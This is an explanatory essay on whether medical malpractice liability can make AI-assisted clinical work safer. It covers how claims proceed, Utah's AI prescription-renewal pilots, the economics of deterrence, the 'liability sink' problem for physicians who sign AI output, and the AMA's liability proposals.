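# Can malpractice liability make AI-assisted clinical work safer?

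## How malpractice claims work and where AI enters clinical care

Medical malpractice liability is the legal duty of a clinician or hospital to pay for an injury that substandard care causes. Most of the evidence on it comes from the United States, where state law mainly governs it and a patient who wants payment must usually bring a claim against a particular doctor or institution and prove it. The payment compensates the patient and should also make clinicians more careful, because carelessness becomes expensive. Lawyers and economists call this second effect deterrence. Over the past few years, AI software has moved into the work these claims cover. It drafts notes, marks up scans, suggests treatments and, in a few pilot programs, renews prescriptions. Whether the threat of a lawsuit can get people to use this software safely depends a good deal on how a claim proceeds and who signs off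 on the software's output.

### One injury, from harm to payment

An invented case illustrates how a malpractice claim works. A 58-year-old bookkeeper takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Her family doctor treats a bladder infection with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and does not order a blood test to check her clotting. On the sixth day she bleeds into her brain. She survives, but her right arm is weak and she cannot return to work. The visit note does not mention warfarin.

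The legal process doesn't start until she or her family finds a lawyer. Malpractice lawyers in the US mostly work for a share of whatever the patient recovers and get nothing if the claim fails, so they have good reason to turn away cases that look weak or small. Her lawyer takes the case, requests the records and pays a doctor to review them. Many states require a medical expert's written support before a suit can go ahead.

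To win, the patient has to show that four things are each more likely than not. The first is that the doctor owed her a duty of care, which comes with taking her on as a patient and which defendants seldom contest. The second is that the doctor breached that duty, and the third is that the breach caused the injury. The fourth is that the injury did harm that a court can compensate with money, such as hospital bills, lost wages and pain. Some states cap the award for pain and suffering.

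Breach is judged against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same specialty would have done in the same situation with the resources available. Most states apply one national standard, but some still give weight to local practice. Jurors do not know how a competent family doctor treats a patient on warfarin, so each side hires a physician to tell them. The patient's expert testifies that a competent doctor would have chosen a different antibiotic. The defense expert answers that many careful doctors prescribe this one and test the patient's clotting a few days later. Courts in many states accept a practice that a respectable minority of the profession follows, but that does not help this doctor, who ordered no test.

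She must also prove causation. Warfarin can cause bleeding on its own, and if her blood pressure was also high, the defense will argue that she might have bled anyway. Her expert has to persuade the jury that, more likely than not, she would not have bled without the antibiotic.

The doctor's malpractice insurer hires the defense lawyer, pays the experts and usually pays the settlement or verdict, up to the policy limit. The two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, which can take years. Most claims never reach a jury. Patients drop some, judges dismiss others, and nearly all payments come through settlements, whose terms both sides must often keep private. The insurer must report a payment on a doctor's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals and licensing boards can search, but the public cannot look up a doctor there. A claim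 like this one can therefore cost an insurer a large sum without producing a published ruling, which is probably part of why rulings on AI in medicine are so scarce.

### Whom the patient can sue

The doctor is the obvious defendant, but the patient may also be able to sue the clinic or hospital. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of its staff, so if the family doctor is an employee, the patient can claim against the clinic without showing that its managers did anything wrong. Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, however, in which case the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. The institution can also be liable for its own negligence, for instance if it chooses software without checking it. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said in Physicians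 Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) that health systems face liability if they fail to vet, oversee and implement AI tools properly.

If software contributed to the injury, its developer is a third possible defendant. The claim could be for negligence or product liability, which makes manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to clinical software because they see it as only advising a doctor, who makes the decision.

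Srivastava says malpractice law does not clearly allocate liability among the three, but that "physicians currently bear the primary legal risk since they sign the record." Her company insures physicians, so it has a reason to emphasize their risk. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois who has no such stake, also says that liability now falls mainly on physicians and hospitals. In six focus groups she ran in the US and Europe, surgeons were skeptical about holding manufacturers liable without a clear defect. The focus groups are evidence of professional opinion, and a court might see it differently.

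### Who approves what the software produces

AI could have entered the bookkeeper's care at several points, and the person who approves the output is not always the same.

The word "warfarin" could be missing because of an ambient scribe, which is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. If the patient mentioned the drug but the draft left it out, the doctor might or might not catch the omission before signing. Signing makes the note legally the doctor's own. The case against the doctor is then almost the same as before, except that the experts must also address how closely a competent doctor reads a drafted note. Srivastava advises physicians to review the notes for accuracy and completeness, since they remain responsible.

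When she reaches the emergency room, a scanner images her head. An image reader, software that looks for signs of disease in scans, may flag a suspected bleed, but a radiologist still reads the scan and signs the report. A few products work without a specialist reading the image. One of them screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye damage, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance for the system and accepts liability for injuries that result from it. Most makers, by contrast, leave the clinician to read the image and take the blame for a bad reading.

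Decision support is software that recommends a diagnosis, test or treatment, or warns against one. It might have warned the doctor about warfarin, or suggested the antibiotic in the first place. Either way, the doctor places the order and is judged by the standard of care. Suppose the software recommends an unconventional treatment that would have suited the patient better, but the doctor gives the standard treatment and the patient does badly. The doctor is normally not liable. If the unconventional treatment is instead wrong for the patient, and the doctor follows the software and the patient is harmed, the doctor is probably liable because the care departed from the standard, and the software's advice is no excuse. A doctor who thinks only about lawsuits will therefore use decision support to confirm what he or she already meant to do. This protects patients from the software's bad advice,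 but it also deprives them of good advice that is not yet standard practice.

This could change, since the standard follows what doctors do. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Physicians Practice that the answer "depends on how pervasive the technology is throughout the field," and he expects the change to come gradually, specialty by specialty. Doctors who refuse to consult the software may eventually have to justify that decision.

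### Prescribing with little or no prior review

Utah has gone furthest toward letting software prescribe. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, a program that suspends particular rules so that companies can test new technology, and in January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there. The price is $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient verifies her identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. The software checks her details against a national prescription network, then either sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office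 of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, including the newer blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban but not warfarin.

The agreement reduces physician review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterward, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. In that last phase, the pharmacist is the only professional who sees most renewals before the patient takes the pills, and can send any of them back to a Doctronic physician. The agreement also allows a named prescriber who has no contact with the patient, and Utah's licensing division agrees not to discipline anyone merely for filling that role. The state has waived its own enforcement of licensing rules, but the patient can still sue.

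So far, doctors have stayed in the process longer than that schedule might suggest. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its opening phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Where they wanted more information, a second physician looked, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians thought the software was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. These are small numbers from Doctronic's own physicians, so I would not treat them as evidence of safety, and the state has started an independent review. Volume is also low. Nonalgorithmic, citing data published by the public radio station KUER, counts 2,317 refill requests from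 January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company still expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

A company called Legion later received state permission to renew psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires its software to agree with physicians more than 98% of the time in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. In October 2026 the state went beyond renewals and let Nolla Health's software write first prescriptions for acne. Physician review in that pilot again loosens in three stages, according to Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

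The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it injures someone. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear whether the company behind AI prescribing software carries the same responsibility. She said the courts have not settled the matter, mostly because nobody has yet brought it to them. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). Yet its terms of service at first disclaimed liability, according to a summary in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Slides from the State of Utah later listed new terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot. With Nolla, the state addressed liability in advance. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence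 Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company's user terms may not disclaim or limit its liability for harm from the software's output.

### How many physicians use AI

These pilots are a tiny part of medical AI. The most widely quoted measure of overall use is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), for which the main professional body of US doctors surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. Its summary describes more than 80% of respondents as current users of AI in their work, which is a little generous. The headline figure of 81% combines the 72% who picked at least one use from a list of 17 with another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 66% for 2024, which Physicians Practice gives as the share of doctors using AI, likewise combines 48% who named a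 use with 18% who were unsure. The share who named a use rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026. The list of uses grew over that period and all the answers are self-reported, but these factors are unlikely to explain all of the increase.

Physicians use AI mostly for paperwork and reading. About 39% use it to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. About 30% use it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% use it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, the category that includes most ambient scribes. Only 17% use it to help with diagnosis. So for most physicians who use AI, the everyday act with legal consequences is signing text that software drafted.

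The association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it, and 31% ranked clear liability frameworks first, more than chose any other action. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among their leading conditions for adopting a tool.

Whether malpractice liability can make AI-assisted care safer depends first on whether the threat of a lawsuit changes what clinicians and hospitals do, or only worries them. If it doesn't change what they do, AI is unlikely to make it do so. If it does, AI might strengthen the threat, because a system that logs every step, as Doctronic has committed to doing, can give a patient's lawyer better evidence than a hurried doctor's memory. AI might also weaken the threat if the doctor being sued neither chose the software nor can inspect it.

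## The case that malpractice liability can make AI use safer

Economists who study accidents see liability as a way to encourage care by making people pay for the harm they cause. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note without reading it saves a little time, while the patient bears the risk that the note is wrong. If the doctor has to pay for the resulting injuries, reading the note becomes worth the time. People who hold this view think malpractice law already gives clinicians and hospitals a reason to use AI carefully, and that courts can apply the law to new software without changing it.

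The idea owes much to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks the book as the most important in half a century on tort theory (tort is the law of civil wrongs, including malpractice). One rule that follows from Calabresi's argument puts the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. When an ambient scribe leaves warfarin out of the bookkeeper's note, the cheapest cost avoider is plausibly her doctor, who heard her mention the drug and only has to read the draft.

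### When checking a draft is worth the time

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard model, in which a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If a precaution costs x and lowers the probability of a harm of size h from p to p′, it is worth taking when x < (p − p′)h.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose reading a drafted note takes two minutes of a doctor's time, worth $6. One patient in 15,000 is injured when the draft goes unread and one in 60,000 when it is read, so reading lowers the risk by 1 in 20,000. If each injury does $500,000 of harm, reading the draft avoids $25 of expected harm for $6, and a doctor who bears the full loss will read it.

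The same arithmetic can also justify reading less. If better software reduces the gain from reading to 1 in 100,000, two minutes of reading avoids only $5 of harm, and the doctor would do better to check the drug list and skim the rest. Tort economists regard this as the right result because the doctor can spend the time on something that helps patients more.

Malpractice law departs from the ideal because a doctor who reads every draft is not negligent and owes nothing for the injuries that still happen. In the example, those injuries amount to about $8 of expected harm per draft. Because the doctor doesn't owe this amount, he or she has no reason to count it when deciding how often to use the scribe. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally leave people doing too much of a risky activity, even when they do it carefully.

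Courts also cannot enforce care that they cannot see. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a court cannot see how carefully a doctor read a note before signing it, but many record systems log when the doctor opened and signed it. If the log shows that a doctor signed a four-page note nine seconds after opening it, the doctor will struggle to persuade a jury that he or she read it all.

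### The two discounts

Few doctors bear the full loss. A negligent injury leads to a payment with probability q, and the person who decided whether to check bears a share s of that payment. The doctor's own expected saving from reading the draft is therefore q × s × $25, which exceeds $6 only if q × s is greater than 0.24.

If half of negligent injuries led to payment and the doctor bore half of each payment, reading the draft would save the doctor $6.25, barely enough to justify the two minutes it takes. If only a fifth led to payment, reading would save $2.50, and a doctor who thought only about money would sign without reading. For the threat of a suit to justify the two minutes, an injury from an unread draft has to cost the doctor more than $120,000 on average, out of $500,000 of harm.

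In theory, courts could cancel the first discount by raising damages. If only one negligent injury in five led to payment, an award of $2.5 million for a $500,000 harm would restore the full incentive. Shavell thinks such awards make sense where injurers often escape liability. But US courts normally award malpractice patients only their losses, and damage caps push awards below that.

The second discount comes mostly from insurance. Shavell argues that insurance need not weaken the incentive if the insurer can see how careful each policyholder is and set premiums to match, since careless doctors then pay more. Malpractice insurers have mostly not done this. According to the Cato Institute's *Reforming Medical Malpractice Insurance* (1991), virtually all physicians had insurance that paid the damages, and their premiums depended very little on their own records, so they all shared the cost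 of one doctor's negligence.

Uncertainty about exactly how much checking a court will demand has the opposite effect. It gives doctors a reason to check somewhat more than necessary, because a little extra care is a much smaller burden than losing a case. This might offset part of the discounts, but it might also produce checking that helps nobody.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. In the example, reading a draft yields a net gain of $19. Even if every injury that still occurred led to a suit with $500,000 in legal costs, the suits would cost about $8 a draft and be worth having. But if doctors went on signing unread drafts, the same suits would cost about $33 a draft and prevent nothing. The economic case therefore depends on doctors changing what they do, and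 a model can't establish that they will.

### Reputation, hospitals and insurers

Supporters of malpractice liability point out that a suit harms a doctor in ways insurance doesn't cover. The doctor loses working days to preparing testimony, worries for years about the outcome and, if the insurer pays, gets an entry in the National Practitioner Data Bank, where hospitals can see it. For a fully insured doctor, these harms have to provide the whole incentive. With the numbers above, if half of negligent injuries led to a claim, the doctor would have to dread each claim as much as a $240,000 loss. That is believable for a surgeon whose hospital position is at stake, but less so for a family doctor facing a routine settlement. Careful doctors who are sued by mistake also suffer most of these harms, so the fear of a suit may make doctors avoid risky patients as well as careless habits.

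The argument is stronger for hospitals. Shavell argues for making employers pay for their employees' negligence mainly because employers often know more about the risk and have more money to lose. A company that hauls toxic waste can train its drivers or buy a safer tanker truck. Likewise, a hospital can test an AI scribe before buying it, give doctors time to review notes, or add a program that compares the recording with the draft and flags any drug missing from the draft.

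Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital's doctors sign 200,000 unread drafts a year, that one negligent injury in five leads to payment, and that the hospital pays its own claims. Unread drafts then cost it $1 million a year in avoidable payments. The hospital has good reason to spend $300,000 a year on a program that halves the risk, because the program would save it $500,000 in payments. An individual doctor who faced the same odds and paid the whole award would have to spend $6 of time on each draft to save $5. Liability too small to change the doctor's behavior can therefore still change the hospital's, because the hospital can buy one fix for every draft. This holds only if the hospital is the party that pays, which is less certain when its doctors are independent contractors.

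Insurers can also set conditions. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), some US malpractice insurers have begun adding terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting coverage to uses the Food and Drug Administration has approved. Some European insurers set lower payment limits or higher deductibles for unvalidated tools. These conditions can influence even doctors who would otherwise pay none of an award, because breaking them puts the doctors' own money at risk. But insurers can more easily restrict which tools are used than how doctors read a particular AI draft, and not every insurer sets such conditions. The Doctors Company, for example, told the magazine that it had no exclusion for AI.

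### Following or rejecting the software's advice

A drafted note is a fairly easy case, because no competent doctor would defend leaving out a blood thinner. Treatment advice is harder, since the software may recommend something most doctors would not do. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through eight scenarios, which vary by whether the software recommends standard care or something else, such as an unusual drug dose, whether the advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

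| Software recommends | Right for this patient? | Doctor | Result | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Injury | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | No, for now |
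| Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Injury | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases. In both, the doctor gave nonstandard care and the patient was hurt, and the software's advice makes no difference to the result. This is why Price and colleagues, quoted in Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, call it legally "safest" to use medical AI only as confirmation.

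In the third row, the software recommends standard care that does not suit the patient, and a doctor who follows it is protected from liability. That should worry anyone who wants malpractice law to make AI safer. The sixth row, in which the doctor rejects good advice, will matter more as software improves, because better software will more often be right when it disagrees with ordinary practice.

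Gerke gave much the same advice six years later, telling *Medical Economics* (2025) that AI is safest for now as a confirmatory tool. But she also thought using AI might be closer to the standard of care than people assume, because of an experiment with potential jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which reported that experiment, found that people were less inclined to hold liable a doctor who had accepted the software's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with adults in the US and Germany and with German physicians. All three groups rated following and rejecting nonstandard AI advice as about equally reasonable.

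These participants read short invented cases and heard no expert witnesses, so a real trial might go differently. If the findings carry over, doctors face less risk of liability in the seventh row's scenario than Price and colleagues predicted. That would make it easier for them to accept good unconventional advice, but the threat of liability would also do less to stop them from accepting bad advice.

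### When not using AI could become negligent

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau make the most ambitious version of this argument in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They argue that once software diagnoses demonstrably better than physicians, malpractice law will require doctors and hospitals to use it.

The argument starts with the T.J. Hooper, one of two tugboats that lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the storm warnings. Coastal carriers had no general custom of carrying radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that going without one was negligent, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a later case he compared the cost of a precaution with the expected gain in safety, a test that lawyers now call the Hand formula. Shavell's model uses essentially the same comparison.

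Courts were slower to apply this reasoning to medicine, where a doctor could usually defend a practice by showing that other doctors did the same. That defense has weakened, and by 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by what was reasonable instead of by what most doctors did. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that writes influential summaries of US law, approved its first on medical malpractice, which Medical Economics describes as a move away from strict reliance on custom. In states that judge doctors by what is reasonable, Froomkin and colleagues expect strong pressure to adopt superior software as soon as the evidence is clear. In other states, they expect that pressure only once most of a specialty already uses the software.

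Medical standards can change quickly. In 1910, a Washington court declined to treat a missing X-ray as clear negligence, since doctors used X-rays only in cases of extreme care. By 1928, an Oregon court had accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be negligent. Diagnostic software might spread even faster, because a hospital can send patient data to a remote system without buying a new machine. In a policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha write that older decision-support tools have helped healthcare organizations prevent injuries and claims, so refusing to adopt new tools could eventually look harmful.

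Moving quickly also has risks. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labor would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but juries kept finding doctors liable. Froomkin and colleagues also fear that if the software is better than doctors, overriding it will carry a serious legal risk, hospitals will train fewer diagnosticians, and eventually too few people will be left who can notice when it is wrong. They would therefore rewrite the standard of care to require meaningful human participation in diagnosis. Without that change, they expect malpractice law to make care safer at first but possibly worse later.

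Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, disputes the first step. She writes about English law, under which a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the practice and can defend it logically. In her view, a better average score does not by itself create a duty to use software, because a doctor needs to know how often it fails for patients like the one being treated, and whether the doctor would fail more often. She thinks a duty arises only when an institution has validated and endorsed the tool and the tool gives doctors enough explanation to judge its output.

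The performance evidence she cites is mixed. A Microsoft system reached up to 85% accuracy on diagnostic case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. In another test, prediction models of a kind that hospitals use missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Software has therefore outperformed physicians on some written cases, but a court would still have to ask about the particular tool and ward. Adoption is also slower than the ease of sending data to a remote server suggests. The National Health Service (NHS) in England lists 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them legally necessary.

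The two positions are closer than they first appear. One of the best examples Froomkin and colleagues give is the automated defibrillator, which became standard equipment for first responders in 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed it. Berz asks for much the same kind of institutional approval. They would disagree about a tool that clearly works but that no professional body has endorsed. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State found negligence in roughly that situation, holding that an eye doctor should have given a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. No other court followed the decision directly, so most doctors probably need not worry about being negligent for not using AI until their specialty society endorses it.

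Endorsement would not require a doctor to follow the software either. Berz notes that English courts already expect doctors who depart from established protocols to explain why, and a similar rule for AI would give them a reason to think about an output before accepting or rejecting it. She adds that a court may draw conclusions against a hospital or vendor that fails to keep or disclose records within its control, which gives both a reason to keep good logs. English courts may test some of this fairly soon. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

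## The case that sign-off puts liability on the wrong person

The economic argument works only if the person who pays for an injury could have prevented it. Many physicians, and some scholars of law and medicine, think this is not true of clinical AI. The doctor who signs usually didn't choose, build or test the software. Often the doctor can't see the information it used and has only seconds to review its output. Signing still makes the doctor responsible for that output, so the lawsuit targets someone who can do little to prevent the next injury. These critics accept that liability can make care safer, but they think it has to reach the people who design the software and decide how clinics use it.

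### Why blame settles on the person who signs

The best-known name for this problem, the moral crumple zone, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over what happened takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers.

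One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Much of the early blame fell on them rather than on the panel's designers. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at cruising altitude, because the autopilot normally flew the plane there, and they stalled it.

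Doctors have a similar worry. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% were concerned about losing skills to AI (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). The survey did not measure actual skill loss.

The legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone is the liability sink, a person who takes the legal blame for a system's failure despite having little power to prevent it. The bookkeeper's doctor heard her mention warfarin and could have found the omission by reading the draft, so a doctor who skipped the reading would be careless rather than a liability sink. An emergency physician who relies on that note a week later is much closer to being one.

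Sign-off can also leave the vendor with no legal reason to improve its software. In the earlier example, one patient in 60,000 suffers an injury even when the doctor reads the draft. Over 10 million drafts, that comes to about $83 million of harm. The doctors owe nothing, because they were careful. If the vendor could halve the harm by spending $2 million on better detection of drug names, it would prevent about $42 million of harm, but the law gives it no reason to do so if it bears none of the loss. It might do so anyway to keep its customers.

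### A doctor with no time to disagree

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a clinic could turn its doctors into liability sinks. They imagine a clinic that buys decision-support software, for example to help detect sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) early. Because research has shown that the software is faster and more accurate than doctors, the clinic stops asking its doctors for full assessments and has them approve or flag the software's suggestions. Approving takes less time, so each doctor gets more patients. Soon no doctor has time to think hard about any one suggestion, and most accept whatever appears on the screen. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

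The clinic made every decision that led to this, but the doctors' names are on the records. Suppose, using the figures from the drafted notes, that a doctor reviews 30 outputs a day and each proper two-minute review prevents $25 of expected harm. If the clinic fills the hour those reviews take with extra patients, it gains $180 worth of the doctor's time but fails to prevent $750 of expected harm. A clinic that doesn't pay for the injuries profits from this, and suing the doctor doesn't change the schedule. Employers do pay for their employees' negligence, though, so the problem is worst where the doctors are independent contractors.

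The scenario is invented, and it depends on how often busy reviewers miss errors, which experiments can test. But Giorgetti and colleagues identify a mistake that regulators could make. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including medical devices, but gives little detail on how to make that oversight effective. Someone assigned to supervise a system is also more likely to be liable when it fails. The three researchers warn that without time and training, oversight mainly serves to identify someone to hold accountable.

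### How the software differs from an X-ray machine

Doctors have always signed for conclusions that rest on machines they didn't build, but Giorgetti and colleagues argue that decision support is different. An X-ray or a heart tracing records the patient's condition and leaves the doctor to interpret it. Decision support combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and returns a recommendation, which the doctor could adopt without further reasoning.

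They also distinguish between kinds of software. Mycin, a 1970s program that helped doctors choose antibiotics, worked from explicit rules, and a doctor can treat such software much like a printed flowchart. Many newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and even engineers can't fully reconstruct how they reach a given answer. A second program can produce an explanation, but the explanation only approximates what the first program did and is sometimes misleading. Physicians also don't always use such explanations well, so the researchers put more faith in training and enough time for review.

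This argument is a little too broad, because it would also apply to a family doctor who relies on a radiologist's report without being able to reconstruct the reading. The more important difference is that the radiologist is answerable for the report, whereas with software the doctor may be the only one answerable. The developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was sued after a patient's death in Alabama but escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

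Vendors often write their terms with the same aim. An essay on the physicians' website KevinMD (2026) criticizes terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's license. The essayist thinks such disclaimers were tolerable when software scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. The essayist advises investors to ask founders how they divide liability between the platform and the prescribing clinician.

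Courts may not always accept these terms. Martin Hilbert, a University of California, Davis professor who studies the social role of algorithms, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was speaking of AI in general, and there are still too few medical rulings to show whether malpractice courts will do the same.

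### The "no-win" argument

In March 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere wrote about the doctor's position in *JAMA Health Forum*, a health policy journal. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* summarizes their argument as a "no-win" scenario, in which hospitals and patients expect physicians to rely on opaque tools while physicians bear full accountability for the outcome. Doctors are blamed both for accepting a wrong recommendation and for overruling a right one, because they made the visible choice.

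This argument goes too far as a description of current US law. In the eight scenarios that Price and colleagues worked through, a doctor who gives standard care is not liable, whatever the software recommends, and mock jurors in later experiments were fairly tolerant of doctors who followed AI advice. But the argument may describe how doctors feel, and it will describe the law better if ignoring good software becomes negligent. The AMA anticipated this in an earlier brief on state legislation, which listed liability for using AI tools and for not using them as a single problem.

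The Johns Hopkins group also argues that the added legal risk and emotional strain can lead to burnout, and burnout to medical errors, so badly placed liability could itself injure patients. The group did not measure this effect. Added burnout would also undermine one of the main reasons for buying the software, since 70% of physicians in the 2026 survey saw AI as a way to automate tasks that contribute to burnout.

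### What the AMA proposes

The AMA has turned this view into proposals for legislation, and its position has become stronger over eight years. In 2018, it committed only to exploring the legal implications of AI in health care. According to Nashville Medical News, it later adopted a policy that whoever requires the use of an AI tool should take on all the applicable liability, and that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses because they are in the best position to manage it. In its comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, the AMA went further and supported limiting physicians' liability for "AI errors and performance issues" generally.

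On October 29, 2026, the AMA released a framework that sets out which parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving AI in care, as *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports. Under the framework, physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools each have distinct duties to keep patients from harm. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA's central argument is that nobody should expect physicians to be the safeguard against harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In the bookkeeper's case, the developer might be responsible for measuring how often its scribe drops a drug, the clinic for giving its doctors time to read the drafts, and the doctor for reading them.

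The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). An indemnification clause is a contract term in which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses. Suppose a patient wins $500,000 from a vendor because its scribe regularly dropped drug names, and the hospital had signed such a clause in the vendor's favor. The hospital reimburses the vendor, which is liable in court but pays nothing, so it has no more reason to fix the scribe than before. A clause can also require the vendor to cover the clinician's losses. The KevinMD essayist wants vendors to offer clinicians this "real indemnification", which would put some money behind their promises about accuracy.

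Two weeks later, the AMA took the more contentious step of calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product. These are lobbying proposals that legislatures would have to enact.

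The AMA's best example is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician may have no way to check what information it used. Legal and medical experts add the case of triage software that misjudges how sick a patient is without the attending doctor's knowledge. If such software had ranked the bookkeeper as a low priority because her record did not mention warfarin, the emergency physician might have reached her an hour late without ever seeing the ranking. A lawsuit against that physician seems unlikely to teach anyone anything useful.

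### Would doctors still read the drafts?

A doctor who can't be sued over a drafted note has less reason to read it. In the earlier arithmetic, reading the note was worthwhile only for a doctor who bore a large enough share of the cost of an injury. A liability shield cuts that share to zero for every injury it covers. Conscience, reputation and the licensing board still give doctors reasons to read, and for many doctors these may be enough, but a supporter of malpractice liability would say that it exists for the doctors who need more.

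The shield's effect depends on what "as intended" means. If it means only using the scribe to write notes, the shield protects the doctor who signs in nine seconds. But most ambient scribes presumably come with an instruction to review the draft before signing. If using the scribe as intended includes following that instruction, doctors still have a reason to read the draft, because the shield doesn't protect those who ignore the instruction. The shield then adds little, though, because a doctor who reads the draft carefully is not negligent anyway. Its main benefit would be to end some lawsuits sooner, which would help a careful doctor facing years of litigation.

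Vendors also write the instructions. A vendor that wanted to keep liability with doctors could tell them to verify every statement against the original record, which busy doctors wouldn't have time to do. The shield would then almost never apply, and the doctor would again be a liability sink. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to define proper use themselves or leave it to the courts.

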